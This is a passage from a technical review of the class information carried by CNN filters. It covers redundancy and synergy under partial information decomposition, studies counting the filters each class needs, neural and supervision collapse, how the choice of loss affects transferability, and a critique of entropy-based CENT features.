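Filter B from the earlier example fires for 90% of the images in classes 1 and 2 and for 10% of those in classes 3 and 4, and it carries 0.531 bits about the class. If the same layer contains an exact copy of B, we can predict the copy's response exactly from B's, so the two filters together still carry 0.531 bits, half the sum of their scores.

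The sum can also be too low. The first section described two filters that each fire for half of all images, agreeing for every cat and disagreeing for every dog. The class is then the exclusive-or of the two responses: the picture shows a dog when exactly one filter fires. There are four equally common cases:

| First filter | Second filter | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | cat |
| 0 | 1 | dog |
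| 1 | 0 | dog |
| 1 | 1 | cat |

If we know only that the first filter fired, the last two rows remain possible, and one is a dog and the other a cat. The same holds for the second filter, so neither carries any class information alone, but the pair carries 1 bit. Removing the filters with the lowest scores would discard both and lose that bit.

Most pairs fall between these extremes. A second filter might fire for the same classes as B but make its errors independently. When the two agree, we can be more confident than with B alone, and together they carry 0.742 bits. Or the second filter might fire for 90% of the images in classes 1 and 3 and 10% of the others, again with independent errors. It then divides the classes differently from B, and the information in the pair equals the sum of the two filters' scores.

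| Pair of filters | Information of each filter alone (bits) | Information of both together (bits) | Sum of the single scores minus the joint information (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B and an exact copy | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| B and a filter for the same classes with independent errors | 0.531 | 0.742 | 0.320 |
| B and a filter for classes 1 and 3 | 0.531 | 1.062 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or pair | 0 | 1 | −1 |

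### Splitting the joint information

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that two filters jointly carry about the class into four parts. Redundant information (R) is available from either filter alone. Unique information is available from only one of them, and each filter has its own share (U₁ and U₂). Synergistic information (S) is available only from the two together. The parts must satisfy

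I(C;Y₁) = R + U₁

I(C;Y₂) = R + U₂

I(C;Y₁,Y₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

We can measure the three quantities on the left, but the right side has four unknowns. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives R − S, which the last column of the table lists.

If no part can be negative, the equations determine every part in the two extreme cases. For B and its copy, the joint information equals that of B alone, so U₂ and S are both zero. By symmetry, U₁ is also zero, so all 0.531 bits are redundant. For the exclusive-or pair, each filter alone carries no information about the class, so R, U₁ and U₂ are all zero and the whole bit is synergistic.

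For the third pair in the table, R − S = 0, so redundancy and synergy are equal, but the equations don't determine their size. The problem is clearest when the filters make no errors. Suppose one filter fires for all images in classes 1 and 2 and only those, and the other for all images in classes 1 and 3 and only those. Each carries 1 bit, and together they identify the class, which takes 2 bits. Since the filters divide the classes differently, each seems to have 1 bit of unique information.

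Williams and Beer's formula gives a different answer. For each class, it takes the smaller of the two filters' specific information values (the D(c) defined earlier), then averages over the classes. Every value here is 1 bit, so the formula gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. Harder and colleagues objected that the two sources are independent and so should not share a bit, as Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) recount in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*. The formula compares how much each filter reveals about a class but does not account for whether they reveal the same thing. The minimum mutual information formula, which *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes as a common choice, sets R to the smaller of I(C;Y₁) and I(C;Y₂) and gives the same result here.

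Critics also found that, oddly, the original formula can give a lower redundancy when the target is described in more detail. Replacing the label "dog" with breed names could therefore lower the redundancy between two filters, even though the filters and images stay the same.

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on the best one. Researchers have proposed many properties that a redundancy measure should have, but some contradict each other, so no formula can satisfy them all. Some approaches allow negative parts, which their proponents interpret as misinformation about the target. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) cites further inconsistency results from 2025 and an impossibility result from 2026.

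The number of parts also grows very quickly, from four for two filters to 18 for three and 166 for four, because one filter may, for example, duplicate information that two others provide only jointly. A full decomposition of a layer with 256 filters is infeasible. For pairs, R − S has the advantage of being the same under every formula that satisfies the three equations.

### Redundancy and synergy in convolutional layers

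Yu and colleagues used R − S for this reason. They trained networks with two convolutional layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and networks with four convolutional layers on HASYv2 (369 classes of handwritten symbols) and Fruits 360 (111 classes of fruit). They varied the number of filters in each layer and applied their matrix-based estimator to batches of 128 images.

For each pair of feature maps T₁ and T₂ in a layer, they calculated

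I(X;T₁) + I(X;T₂) − I(X;T₁,T₂)

where X is the input image. They expressed the result as a share of the joint information and averaged it over all pairs. The average was always positive, which means more redundancy than synergy, but it fell as they added filters. Yu and colleagues describe this as synergy gradually coming to dominate, and suggest it as one reason why more filters can improve classification. However, a positive value means that redundancy is still larger.

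This measure concerns information about the image, and for that target a positive value is almost guaranteed. As the last section noted, I(X;T) equals H(T) in a network without added noise. The expression then becomes

H(T₁) + H(T₂) − H(T₁,T₂) = I(T₁;T₂)

which cannot be negative, whatever the network has learned. The measure therefore describes how strongly two maps depend on each other, and its fall suggests that this dependence is weaker in wider layers. It does not show how the maps share class information. The exclusive-or filters make the difference clear. Each carries 1 bit about the image and the pair carries 2 bits, so R − S is 0, but for the class it is −1.

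A second measure, which Yu and colleagues call weighted non-redundant information, equals U₁ + U₂ + 2S. As shares of the joint information, the two measures always add up to 100%, so a rise in the second is the same finding as a fall in the first.

The layers' total information about the image levelled off with only a few filters. On Fruits 360, it reached its maximum of 4.73 bits, the average entropy of a batch of images, with just 6, 12 and 16 filters in the first three layers. Adding more filters still raised accuracy at first, so this total is a poor guide to how many filters a network needs. The estimator may partly cause the levelling off, because its values move towards their maximum when many filters are combined.

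Yu and colleagues did use class labels in a separate test. They selected filters one at a time, each time estimating how much class information the unselected filters could still add. They stopped when a new filter reduced that amount no more than the same filter with its responses shuffled among the images. They kept 5 of 128 filters in the second convolutional layer of a digit network, and 21 of 512 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. They think the method probably underestimates the number needed. One possible reason is that a few filters are enough to make every image in a batch distinct under the estimator, which leaves no class information for the other filters to add.

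*Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) also measures information about the label, but in groups of features instead of single filters. It splits CIFAR-10 images into bands, for example by spatial frequency, and finds large amounts of redundant and synergistic information between bands but little unique information. Bands made from a trained network's intermediate features are redundant too, so training does not fully remove the redundancy in the images. The low unique information should be interpreted with some caution because it can depend on the formula used. Minimum mutual information, for instance, always sets at least one of the two unique parts to zero.

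### How many filters does a class need?

Agrawal and colleagues used classification performance to measure how many filters are needed to recognize each class. They recorded the strongest response of each of the 256 filters in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer to each image. For each PASCAL class, they trained a linear classifier on all 256 responses to separate that class from the others. They ranked the filters by the size of their weights in this classifier, then trained new classifiers on only the top filter, the top two, three, five and so on. The table gives the number of filters needed to reach 50% and 90% of the average precision obtained with all 256, before and after fine-tuning on PASCAL.

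| Class | Filters for 50%, before fine-tuning | Filters for 50%, after | Filters for 90%, before fine-tuning | Filters for 90%, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Cat | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 2 | 30 | 25 |
| Dog | 2 | 3 | 30 | 35 |
| Bird | 15 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Sofa | 25 | 15 | 100 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 10 | 100 | 50 |

A single filter reached half of the full performance for people, but getting close to it took many more. Across all 20 classes, the median number of filters needed for 90% of full performance was 40 before fine-tuning and 35 after. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that most of the code is distributed, meaning that several filters must fire together to identify a class.

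These counts are approximate. The subset sizes jump from 50 to 80 to 100, so a count of 100 means only that 80 filters were too few. A smaller set than the one reported might also do as well, because the ranking may not give the best subset. For example, if two filters are duplicates, a linear classifier can split the weight between them, and both may rank below a less informative filter. A linear classifier also cannot use the exclusive-or pair, so class information of that kind would not appear in either the ranking or the performance.

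Fine-tuning had a much larger effect in fc-7, the last layer before the class scores. The median number of units needed for 90% fell from 36 to between 7 and 8, and one unit was enough for 50% in 18 of the 20 classes. This agrees with the earlier finding that fine-tuning made units in the top layers more selective.

In the same experiment, Agrawal and colleagues also examined whether different classes use the same filters. They took the 50 highest-ranked filters in the fifth layer for each class and calculated the fraction each pair of classes shared. Two random sets of 50 from the layer's 256 filters would share 19.5% on average. They report little overlap, although related classes were more likely to share filters.

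But the overlap could not have been very small. Twenty sets of 50 contain 1,000 entries for only 256 filters, so the average filter belongs to almost four sets. Even if the entries were spread as evenly as possible, two classes would share 15.4% of their filters on average. Overlap near the chance level is therefore weak evidence that each class has filters of its own.

### Nine filters per class

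In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) obtained a much smaller count for the same layer of a fine-tuned AlexNet, an average of nine of the 256 filters per class. They set one filter's feature map to zero at a time and measured the average fall in the network's score for the correct class. They called a filter discriminative for a class if this fall exceeded two standard deviations of the 256 values for that class.

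The cut-off itself limits how many filters are selected. If the changes in score were just normally distributed noise around zero, about six filters would pass. Removing filters in groups gives better evidence that the selected ones matter. The average score with all filters was 69.2. It fell by 48.6 when Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues removed a class's discriminative filters together, but by only 28.8 when they removed all the others. A handful of filters therefore had more influence than the remaining 247 or so, though the larger group still contributed substantially.

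This result is compatible with the larger counts from Agrawal and colleagues. Nine filters can influence a score the most while many others each contribute a little, and reaching 90% of full performance requires some of the others too.

In total, 105 filters were discriminative for at least one of the 16 classes tested, from which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues infer that there is little sharing between classes. But if each class had nine filters drawn at random, we would expect about 112 different filters, so the classes shared about as much as chance would predict. Some filters also responded to different things in different classes, such as one that responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. We cannot tell from its response alone which of these is present, but it may help when combined with other filters.

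Human judges decided that about four of the nine discriminative filters responded consistently to a recognisable part of the object, compared with only 7% of all filters. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also tried to build detectors for 105 object parts (the same number as the discriminative filters, by coincidence), and this experiment shows what goes wrong when one selects filters by their individual scores. They compared four ways of choosing filters from the fifth layer for each part:

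| Filters used to detect a part | Mean average precision (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Best single filter | 19.0 |
| Several filters with the best individual scores | 18.8 |
| The same number of filters, chosen as a set | 24.2 |
| All 256 filters | 9.2 |

One study used a genetic algorithm to choose filters as a set. The algorithm starts with random sets and repeatedly combines and alters the most successful ones. It selected about 19 filters per object part on average, and 57% of these were not among the filters with the best individual scores. Those top-scoring filters often responded to the same visual aspect of a part. In one car picture, they found two wheels but could not accurately locate a third, smaller one, while the set chosen together located all three.

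Some of the improvement may be overfitting, since the algorithm selected its filters using the test images. Adding a filter can never lower the joint mutual information, so the poor result for all 256 filters doesn't mean that they carry less information together than a subset of them. The detector accepted every location that any filter proposed, so extra filters added false detections.

### Could ten filters identify 1,000 classes?

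Chaddad and colleagues estimate that log₂ N ideal filters could code N classes, but they present this as an intuition and a subject for future work, and do not test it. The arithmetic is correct for on/off filters. Nine filters have 512 possible combinations of responses, too few for 1,000 classes, while ten have 1,024, which is enough. Entropy gives the same result, since 1,000 equally common classes have an entropy of 9.97 bits and each on/off filter can carry at most 1 bit, so at least ten filters are needed.

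Ten filters are enough to distinguish 1,000 classes only if each one fires for every image of about 500 classes and for no image of the rest. Each filter must also provide information that the other nine do not.

Even a modest error rate makes such a code unreliable. Suppose each of the ten filters gives the wrong response to 10% of images, independently of the others. All ten are right for only 35% of images (0.9¹⁰), and almost any error produces the code of another class. If the network used a majority vote of three filters for each split, it would need 30 filters and get all ten splits right for 75% of images. With five per split, it would need 50 filters and reach 92%. Redundancy that looks wasteful in a count of bits can therefore make classification much more reliable, provided the filters do not all make the same errors.

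Filters that each detect a single class are even further from the ideal because each one, like the perfect Monarch detector, carries very little information. A code made only of such detectors would need 999 filters to distinguish 1,000 classes, and the last class would be the one that activates none of them.

However, log₂ N is not a strict minimum for real networks, because their responses are graded. A single filter that gave a different value for each of 1,000 classes would carry all 9.97 bits. A single one of the CENT features to which Chaddad and colleagues apply the idea could do the same, since an entropy can take many values.

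The final layer could easily decode a ten-filter code. For each class, it could give positive weights to the filters that should fire and negative weights to those that should not, and adjust the bias so that the score counts the matching responses. Computing the code is harder. A group of 500 classes that includes teapots, hawks and lorries may share no visible feature that the other 500 lack. A wheel or a patch of fur is easier to detect, but it gives evidence about only some of the classes, and it may be out of view when the object is turned. The cross-entropy loss also has no penalty for using many filters or duplicating information, so training does not directly favour a minimal code.

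## Why training on some classes can leave filters uninformative about others

A network trained to distinguish dogs from cats is not directly trained to distinguish poodles from beagles. Both breeds have the label "dog", and the cross-entropy loss depends on a photograph only through the probability that the network gives to its label. Two networks that give every training image the same probabilities therefore have the same loss, even if only one of them responds differently to the two breeds.

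A single training step illustrates this. Let h be the list of responses in the last layer before the class scores, and let w_dog and w_cat be the weights that convert h into the two scores. For a photograph of a dog, the loss falls fastest when h changes in proportion to

p(cat) · (w_dog − w_cat)

where p(cat) is the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. The direction is the same for every dog, whatever its breed, and the change shrinks as p(cat) approaches zero. If poodles and beagles differ only at right angles to this direction, the difference has no effect on the scores, so the loss neither rewards nor penalises it. Training adjusts weights, not h itself, but the loss affects the earlier layers only through h.

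A network trained only to recognise dogs can still have filters that distinguish breeds. A filter for curly fur helps to recognise dogs even if it fires mainly for poodles, and training may leave other breed differences unchanged. But many training procedures add weight decay, a small penalty on large weights, which tends to shrink responses that don't help reduce the loss. How much breed information the network keeps therefore depends on more than the loss.

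### Two worked cases

Filter A from the earlier example fires for 90% of the images in class 1 and for 10% of those in the other three classes. Let Y be 1 if the filter fires for an image and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows what happens when we keep the filter and replace the four training classes with four new ones, again equally common.

| Classes shown to filter A | Chance of firing for each class | Entropy of the response (bits) | Conditional entropy given the class (bits) | Mutual information with the class (bits) |
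| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The four training classes | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.469 | 0.412 |
| New classes, all unlike class 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| New classes, two of them somewhat like class 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.849 | 0.698 | 0.151 |

If none of the new classes resembles class 1, the conditional entropy stays at 0.469 bits, but the filter no longer carries any class information because its response is as predictable without knowing the class as with it.

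This contradicts Chaddad and colleagues' assumption, which underlies CENT features, that a filter's responses have high entropy for classes it is uninformative about. Here the conditional entropy is the same whether the filter is informative or not. In the last row, it even rises as the filter regains some information about the new classes. If class 1 were dogs, the new classes in that row could be wolves, foxes, teapots and lorries. The filter was never trained to separate wolves from teapots, but it does so to some extent because wolves look like dogs.

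The other case concerns a whole layer. Suppose that Y, the full output of a dog-and-cat network's last layer, is the same for every dog and takes another value for every cat. If the photographs show four breeds of dog and four of cat, all equally common, identifying the breed takes 3 bits. Y supplies 1 bit by separating dogs from cats, but not the other 2, because it doesn't vary between breeds of the same animal. The class scores depend only on Y, so they cannot restore the missing breed information, although earlier layers may still contain it.

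Such a collapse is less damaging when there are more training classes. If every image, including images of new classes, lands on one of K points, the layer's output carries at most log₂ K bits about any set of labels. The limit is 1 bit for two training classes and almost 10 bits for 1,000. Distinguishing ten equally common new classes takes only 3.32 bits, so it could still be possible with 1,000 training classes if images of different new classes land on different points. Adding training classes doesn't help distinguish subdivisions of an existing one, because all its images still land on the same point.

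### Neural collapse

Real networks can come close to the second case. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks whose training continues after they classify every training image correctly. During this terminal phase, the last-layer responses to training images of the same class converge on the class average, a tendency called neural collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds that the class averages move as far apart as possible and that the final weights align with them, and describes this structure as often beneficial. (Model collapse, the review's main subject, is a different problem, in which generative models deteriorate because they learn from their own output.)

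*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) measures collapse by dividing the variance of responses within classes by the variance between class averages. This ratio approaches zero as collapse proceeds.

A filter's response can still contain information about breeds when the ratio is close to zero. Suppose a filter's pooled response is 10 for every poodle, 10.1 for every beagle and 0 for every cat. If half the images show cats and the two breeds are equally common, the ratio is only about 0.00005, yet the exact response identifies the breed of every dog. The information is hard to use, because a little noise or a bin one unit wide would hide the difference. But it disappears entirely only if the two responses become equal.

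Hui and colleagues trained several standard networks on five collections of small images, continuing well past zero training error. The ratio for training images often fell to nearly zero, though it stayed higher on some collections. For test images it never became negligible. Enlarging the training set made the test images cluster more tightly and the training images less tightly, at least within the training time they used.

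They also argue that complete collapse of new images onto the correct points is unrealistic. It would have to occur for training sets of any size, so even a network trained on ten images would sort new ones as accurately as any classifier could. In a weaker version, every new image lands on one of the points, but possibly the wrong one. This is possible in principle, but they did not find it either.

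New photographs of dogs will therefore still produce different responses, and those differences may contain information about the breed. A researcher who measured that information only on the network's training images could find much less of it than on new images.

Hui and colleagues also tested whether collapse makes a network less useful for a finer task. They grouped eight CIFAR-10 classes into vehicles and animals and trained a network on 20,000 images with only these two labels, saving copies at several points during training. They then trained each copy to distinguish all eight classes, using another 10,000 images and adjusting all the weights. Copies with more collapse ended up less accurate. The same happened with handwritten digits, when a network first learned to tell odd from even and then to distinguish all ten digits.

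A network that had collapsed completely on new images would do much worse if its weights were then frozen. If its output mapped ten equally common classes to two points, five classes to each, even the best classifier using that output could only guess among five classes, so its accuracy could not exceed 20%.

The experiments closely resemble the dog-and-cat example, because the network first learns coarse labels and then needs finer ones. But comparing copies from the same training run does not isolate the effect of collapse, because a later copy has both more collapse and more training on the two coarse labels, and the extra training could harm it in other ways.

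By contrast, Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) report in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, from both theory and experiments, that neural collapse carries over to new images of the training classes and to entirely new classes. They use this to explain why a network trained on many classes can learn to recognise others from a few examples. If the responses to each new class cluster tightly around their average, a few labelled images are enough to locate that average.

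Hui and colleagues object that this clustering does not meet their definition of collapse, which requires the spread to vanish as training continues on a training set of fixed size. But new classes are easy to learn if their clusters are small compared with the distances between them, even without complete collapse.

The number of training classes may explain much of the apparent conflict. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) reports that, in Galanti and colleagues' theory, collapse on the training classes leads to small errors on new classes if there are enough training classes and enough images of each. Hui and colleagues trained on only two classes. The review also notes that one abnormal pair of new classes can make one of the theory's guarantees useless. Poodles and beagles could be such a pair for a network trained on dogs and cats, since its average responses to the two breeds may be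 nearly identical.

### Supervision collapse on unseen classes

In *CrossTransformers*, Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020) use "supervision collapse" to mean the loss of any information that a network does not need for its training labels. They studied prototypical networks, which learn to recognise new classes from a few labelled examples. The network averages its responses to the examples of each new class, then assigns every other image to the class with the nearest average.

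When trained on 712 ImageNet classes, networks of this kind classify images from unseen ImageNet classes with about 50% accuracy, compared with about 5% for random guessing. An equivalent classifier trained on the unseen classes reaches about 84%. That classifier could also learn features that the first networks never acquired, so the 34-point gap does not measure lost information. For example, a feature that helps to recognise screws may be missing because no training class required it, rather than because training removed it.

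Doersch and colleagues also used the network's responses to find the nearest neighbours of test images among images from both training and unseen classes. Only 5% of the neighbours came from the same class as the test image. Many of the wrong ones came from a single training class. One image of a screw, for example, matched several photographs of buckeyes (the nuts of a kind of horse chestnut), including one of a pile that looked nothing like the screw. The researchers suggest that the network had learned a pattern that distinguishes buckeyes from the other training classes, and that its responses did not reflect other similarities.

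Even so, 5% is far above chance. With 712 training classes and 130 unseen ones, random neighbours would match about 0.1% of the time if all classes were equally common. So the responses still contain information about the unseen classes, but it has little influence on which images count as similar.

As a remedy, Doersch and colleagues changed half of the training tasks so that every image became its own class. The network received two versions of each image, with different crops and colours, and had to match them to each other rather than to other images. This is a form of self-supervised learning, which needs no human labels. In these tasks, photographs of two different aeroplanes count as different classes even if they have the same label, so the loss falls when the network distinguishes between them.

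The table gives accuracy on unseen classes from several collections. The last column is for a different design, described below, which learned only from the original labels.

| Test images | Prototypical network, labels only (%) | Prototypical network with self-supervised tasks (%) | CrossTransformer, labels only (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unseen ImageNet classes | 52.5 | 53.7 | 61.9 |
| Birds | 72.8 | 74.1 | 84.1 |
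| Fungi | 42.2 | 40.7 | 52.5 |
| Aircraft | 56.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| Traffic signs | 54.4 | 58.1 | 70.5 |
| Handwritten characters (OmniGlot) | 49.9 | 68.5 | 76.5 |

The self-supervised tasks helped most with handwritten characters, which look least like ImageNet photographs. The change for birds was small, and ImageNet already has many bird classes (20 in the training set). Using the altered images with the ordinary labels lowered accuracy on most collections, so the altered images alone do not explain the improvements.

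All commercial aeroplanes share one ImageNet class, so the aircraft test resembles the case of dog breeds. Doersch and colleagues conclude from the improvement on the aircraft test that self-supervised tasks recovered features lost to supervision collapse. But the gain was only 1.6 points in the version of the network shown here. A version that handled batch normalisation differently gained 2.8 points on aircraft but lost 10.8 points on birds.

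CrossTransformers performed much better on aircraft. A prototypical network reduces each feature map to one number. A CrossTransformer keeps the maps and uses them to match and compare corresponding parts of two images, such as their engines. It reached 79.7% accuracy on aircraft without self-supervised tasks, and adding them raised accuracy only to 82.1%. Training with coarse labels can therefore produce responses that distinguish types of aeroplane. This doesn't prove that the prototypical network's maps contained the same information, because the CrossTransformer was trained separately and used maps with more positions.

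### Separating the training classes too well

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, kept the training classes fixed and changed the loss. They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on ImageNet with nine losses, producing eight networks for each. They then trained linear classifiers on the pooled responses from the last layer before the class scores to recognise the classes in eight other image collections.

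They measured how far each network had separated its training classes with the index

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance between any two images)

Distance here is one minus the cosine of the angle between two images' lists of responses. The index is 0 if images of the same class are no closer than other images, and 1 if all images of a class give responses in the same direction.

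The table shows six of the nine losses. Label smoothing trains the network to leave a little probability on the wrong classes. The logit penalty discourages large class scores. Cosine softmax bases the scores on angles alone, and squared error compares the scores with fixed targets. The cars are labelled by model and the pets by breed.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation on ImageNet | Cars, network unchanged (%) | Cars, after fine-tuning (%) | Pets, network unchanged (%) |
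| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.35 | 60.3 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 54.8 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy (a yes-or-no question for each class) | 77.9 | 0.43 | 56.1 | 91.8 | 92.5 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.60 | 48.3 | 91.2 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 36.7 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 15.3 | 91.4 | 84.7 |

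Ordinary softmax cross-entropy gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy but the most useful responses for most other datasets. Losses that produced greater class separation tended to give lower average accuracy on the other datasets, with a rank correlation of −0.93 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orderings).

Losses differ in many ways, so a correlation across them could have other explanations. Kornblith and colleagues therefore varied only the temperature of the cosine softmax loss. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6% but increased class separation from 0.56 to 0.77. Accuracy fell from 45.1% to 25.7% on cars and from 82.2% to 63.2% on flowers. This is stronger evidence that useful variation within classes shrinks as training separates the classes further.

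Greater class separation helps when the new task uses the old classes. When Kornblith and colleagues discarded the final weights and relearned the ImageNet classes from 40,000 new images, networks with greater separation did better. The pets are an intermediate case, because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Accuracy on the pets was highest with slightly more separation than ordinary cross-entropy gives.

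These accuracies measure usable information, so the fall for cars does not prove that the responses no longer determine a car's model. The problem isn't limited to linear classifiers, because the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers also fell, from 28.9% with softmax cross-entropy to 9.1% with squared error. This may be partly because filters that rarely fire can carry only a little class information. With squared error, cosine softmax and one other loss, fewer than a quarter of the pooled responses were above zero, compared with 92.8% for softmax cross-entropy.

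Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the differences for cars. Averaged across all eight collections, the best loss beat softmax cross-entropy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Other parts of the network therefore retained the information needed for the new classes, or at least a good starting point for learning it.

### Early and late layers

Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained with different losses, layer by layer. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures how far two layers agree on which images are close together. The networks were much alike in their early and middle layers, and consistent differences appeared only in the last third. Fine-tuning changes these late layers substantially, which explains why the original loss matters so little afterwards.

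A small experiment by Hui and colleagues found a similar pattern. In a network with three hidden layers, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, the last layer collapsed first and most, the layer before it collapsed later and less, and the first layer collapsed least. They call this cascading collapse and present it as preliminary. The network had no convolutional filters, so the result may not apply to them in the same way.

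Agrawal and colleagues measured how each layer of AlexNet develops during training on ImageNet. They stopped training at various points and tested classifiers based on each layer's responses to PASCAL photographs, without fine-tuning. The table gives the classifiers' mean average precision. Five thousand iterations, or training steps, are about one pass through the ImageNet training images.

| Layer | 5,000 iterations | 15,000 iterations | 50,000 iterations | 305,000 iterations |
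| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv-1 | 23.0 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.4 |
| conv-3 | 34.2 | 46.8 | 48.6 | 50.5 |
| conv-5 | 33.0 | 53.4 | 57.3 | 65.6 |
| fc-6 | 34.2 | 59.7 | 63.5 | 72.1 |
| fc-7 | 30.9 | 61.3 | 65.9 | 74.3 |

The first layer, conv-1, had reached 94% of its final precision after 5,000 iterations. At that point fc-7, the layer closest to the class scores, was worse than every layer except conv-1. By 15,000 iterations fc-7 was the best, and it kept improving up to 305,000, reaching a precision of 74.3. Extending ImageNet training from 50,000 to 305,000 iterations also improved PASCAL object detection results after fine-tuning, from 50.2 to 55.4.

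Agrawal and colleagues conclude that fitting the network more closely to ImageNet produces a general representation. Their results show that training on one set of classes doesn't steadily remove information about all others. Early in training, a late layer may carry little usable information about new classes because it hasn't learned much yet.

However, PASCAL is a favourable test because it groups ImageNet's separate classes for many kinds of bird and breeds of dog and cat into "bird", "dog" and "cat". A network that can recognise a dog's breed already has the information needed to recognise a dog. In Hui and colleagues' experiments, where collapse was associated with worse results, the network had to transfer from coarse labels to finer ones.

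Longer training also doesn't always increase class separation. Kornblith and colleagues found that when ResNet-50 was trained with softmax cross-entropy, class separation peaked early and then fell, whereas with the other losses it levelled off or kept rising. If AlexNet behaved similarly, the later iterations could have added useful features without removing the variation within classes.

In practice, early layers are not a good source of information about new classes, even though they are less specialised. The precision of conv-1 never rose above 25, although by the data processing inequality its complete output contains at least as much class information as any later layer's. Late layers, despite their specialisation, are usually the better choice for new classes close to the training classes. A middle layer may be a better compromise for distant classes or fine subdivisions.

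### The CENT test on new categories

Chaddad and colleagues tested their entropy features on ten categories from Caltech-101, a collection of labelled pictures, using 30 images per category. The categories were anchor, Buddha, chandelier, gramophone, lotus, metronome, minaret, Snoopy, stapler and yin-yang. They report that none of the ten appears in the ImageNet data used to train the network, VGG-F.

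Chaddad and colleagues trained random forests to separate each category from the other nine, using either the 1,088 entropies or the network's 1,000 softmax class probabilities. They found "virtually identical" AUCs for the two sets of features and conclude that entropies throughout the network may be an effective way to model unseen classes.

Nasiri reports a mean AUC of 0.989 for the entropies and 0.993 for the class probabilities. A paired t-test on the ten categories gives p = 0.38, meaning a difference at least this large would occur 38% of the time if the two methods were equally good on average. But these means appear to describe an altered set of categories, because Nasiri reports them after the results of an experiment that replaced anchor and gramophone with paintings by Jean-Paul Riopelle and Jackson Pollock.

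The main text presents the replacement as a test of two similar categories, but an appendix gives another reason, that anchor and gramophone "do not show a good performance in classification". Removing poorly classified categories tends to raise the average, so 0.989 and 0.993 are probably too high for the original ten. For those ten, Nasiri shows only ROC curves, which look much the same for the two methods. The thesis also describes the evaluation as ten-fold cross-validation in one place and five-fold in another.

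With averages this close to 1, the test has little power to tell the methods apart. If every category has 30 images, an average image of the target category ranks below about three of the 270 other images at an AUC of 0.989, and below about two at 0.993. The lack of a significant difference also does not show that the methods are equal. From Nasiri's figures, the 95% confidence interval runs from an advantage of 1.5 percentage points for the class probabilities to one of 0.6 points for the entropies. This interval is calculated as if the ten AUCs were independent, although they come from overlapping sets of images.

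The class probabilities separate the new categories almost perfectly, even though they come from the layer most closely tied to the training labels. Training on 1,000 classes evidently did not remove the information needed to tell these categories apart. An unseen object can produce a recognisable pattern of probabilities across the training classes, much as the wolves in the earlier example made the dog filter fire.

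The new categories may also resemble the training classes. No training class is named "lotus", but if the labels include other flowers, the network already has filters for petals. A better test would measure how similar each new category is to its closest training class and check whether accuracy falls as similarity decreases.

The experiment also does not show that the filters had to be trained. Snoopy and yin-yang pictures are mostly drawings with large flat areas, whereas a chandelier has much fine detail, so entropies from filters with random weights might separate them well. As with the brain scans, repeating the test with an untrained network would show how much training adds.

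The forests relied mainly on entropies from the deeper layers, which is weak evidence that the trained features mattered. Even in an untrained network, deeper layers respond to larger patches of the image and might be more useful for that reason.

Nasiri also tested a finer distinction, between 50 paintings by Riopelle and 50 by Pollock, and the entropies did slightly better than the class probabilities. Both painters' work is abstract, so the forest had to rely on differences in texture and technique instead of recognisable objects. Entropies suit that task because they summarise the texture of a feature map and include the early layers, where training on object labels has the least effect.

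## Does a filter's class information show what the network relies on?

A filter can carry class information that the rest of the network does not use. Filter B from the earlier example, which fires mainly for classes 1 and 2, carries 0.531 bits about the class. This is still true if the next layer gives B a weight of zero, although no class score then depends on B. A network can also rely on a filter that carries no class information. A filter that outputs 5 for every image carries none, but it adds a constant to every sum that includes it, and the network may misclassify many images if that constant is removed.

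Mutual information depends only on the responses and the labels, so it can't show which filters the network uses. To find out, researchers have to intervene. They can ablate a filter in a trained network (fix its output, usually at zero) and measure how performance changes. They can also alter the training so that the filters become more or less selective, and measure how well the resulting network performs.

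### Removing one filter at a time

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether class-selective filters matter more than others. They studied a fully connected network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST digits, a convolutional network with 11 layers trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They calculated the class selectivity index of each unit, counting a convolutional filter as one unit. They then set the unit's output to zero for every image, measured the change in loss on test images, and compared the units' ranking by selectivity with their ranking by change in loss.

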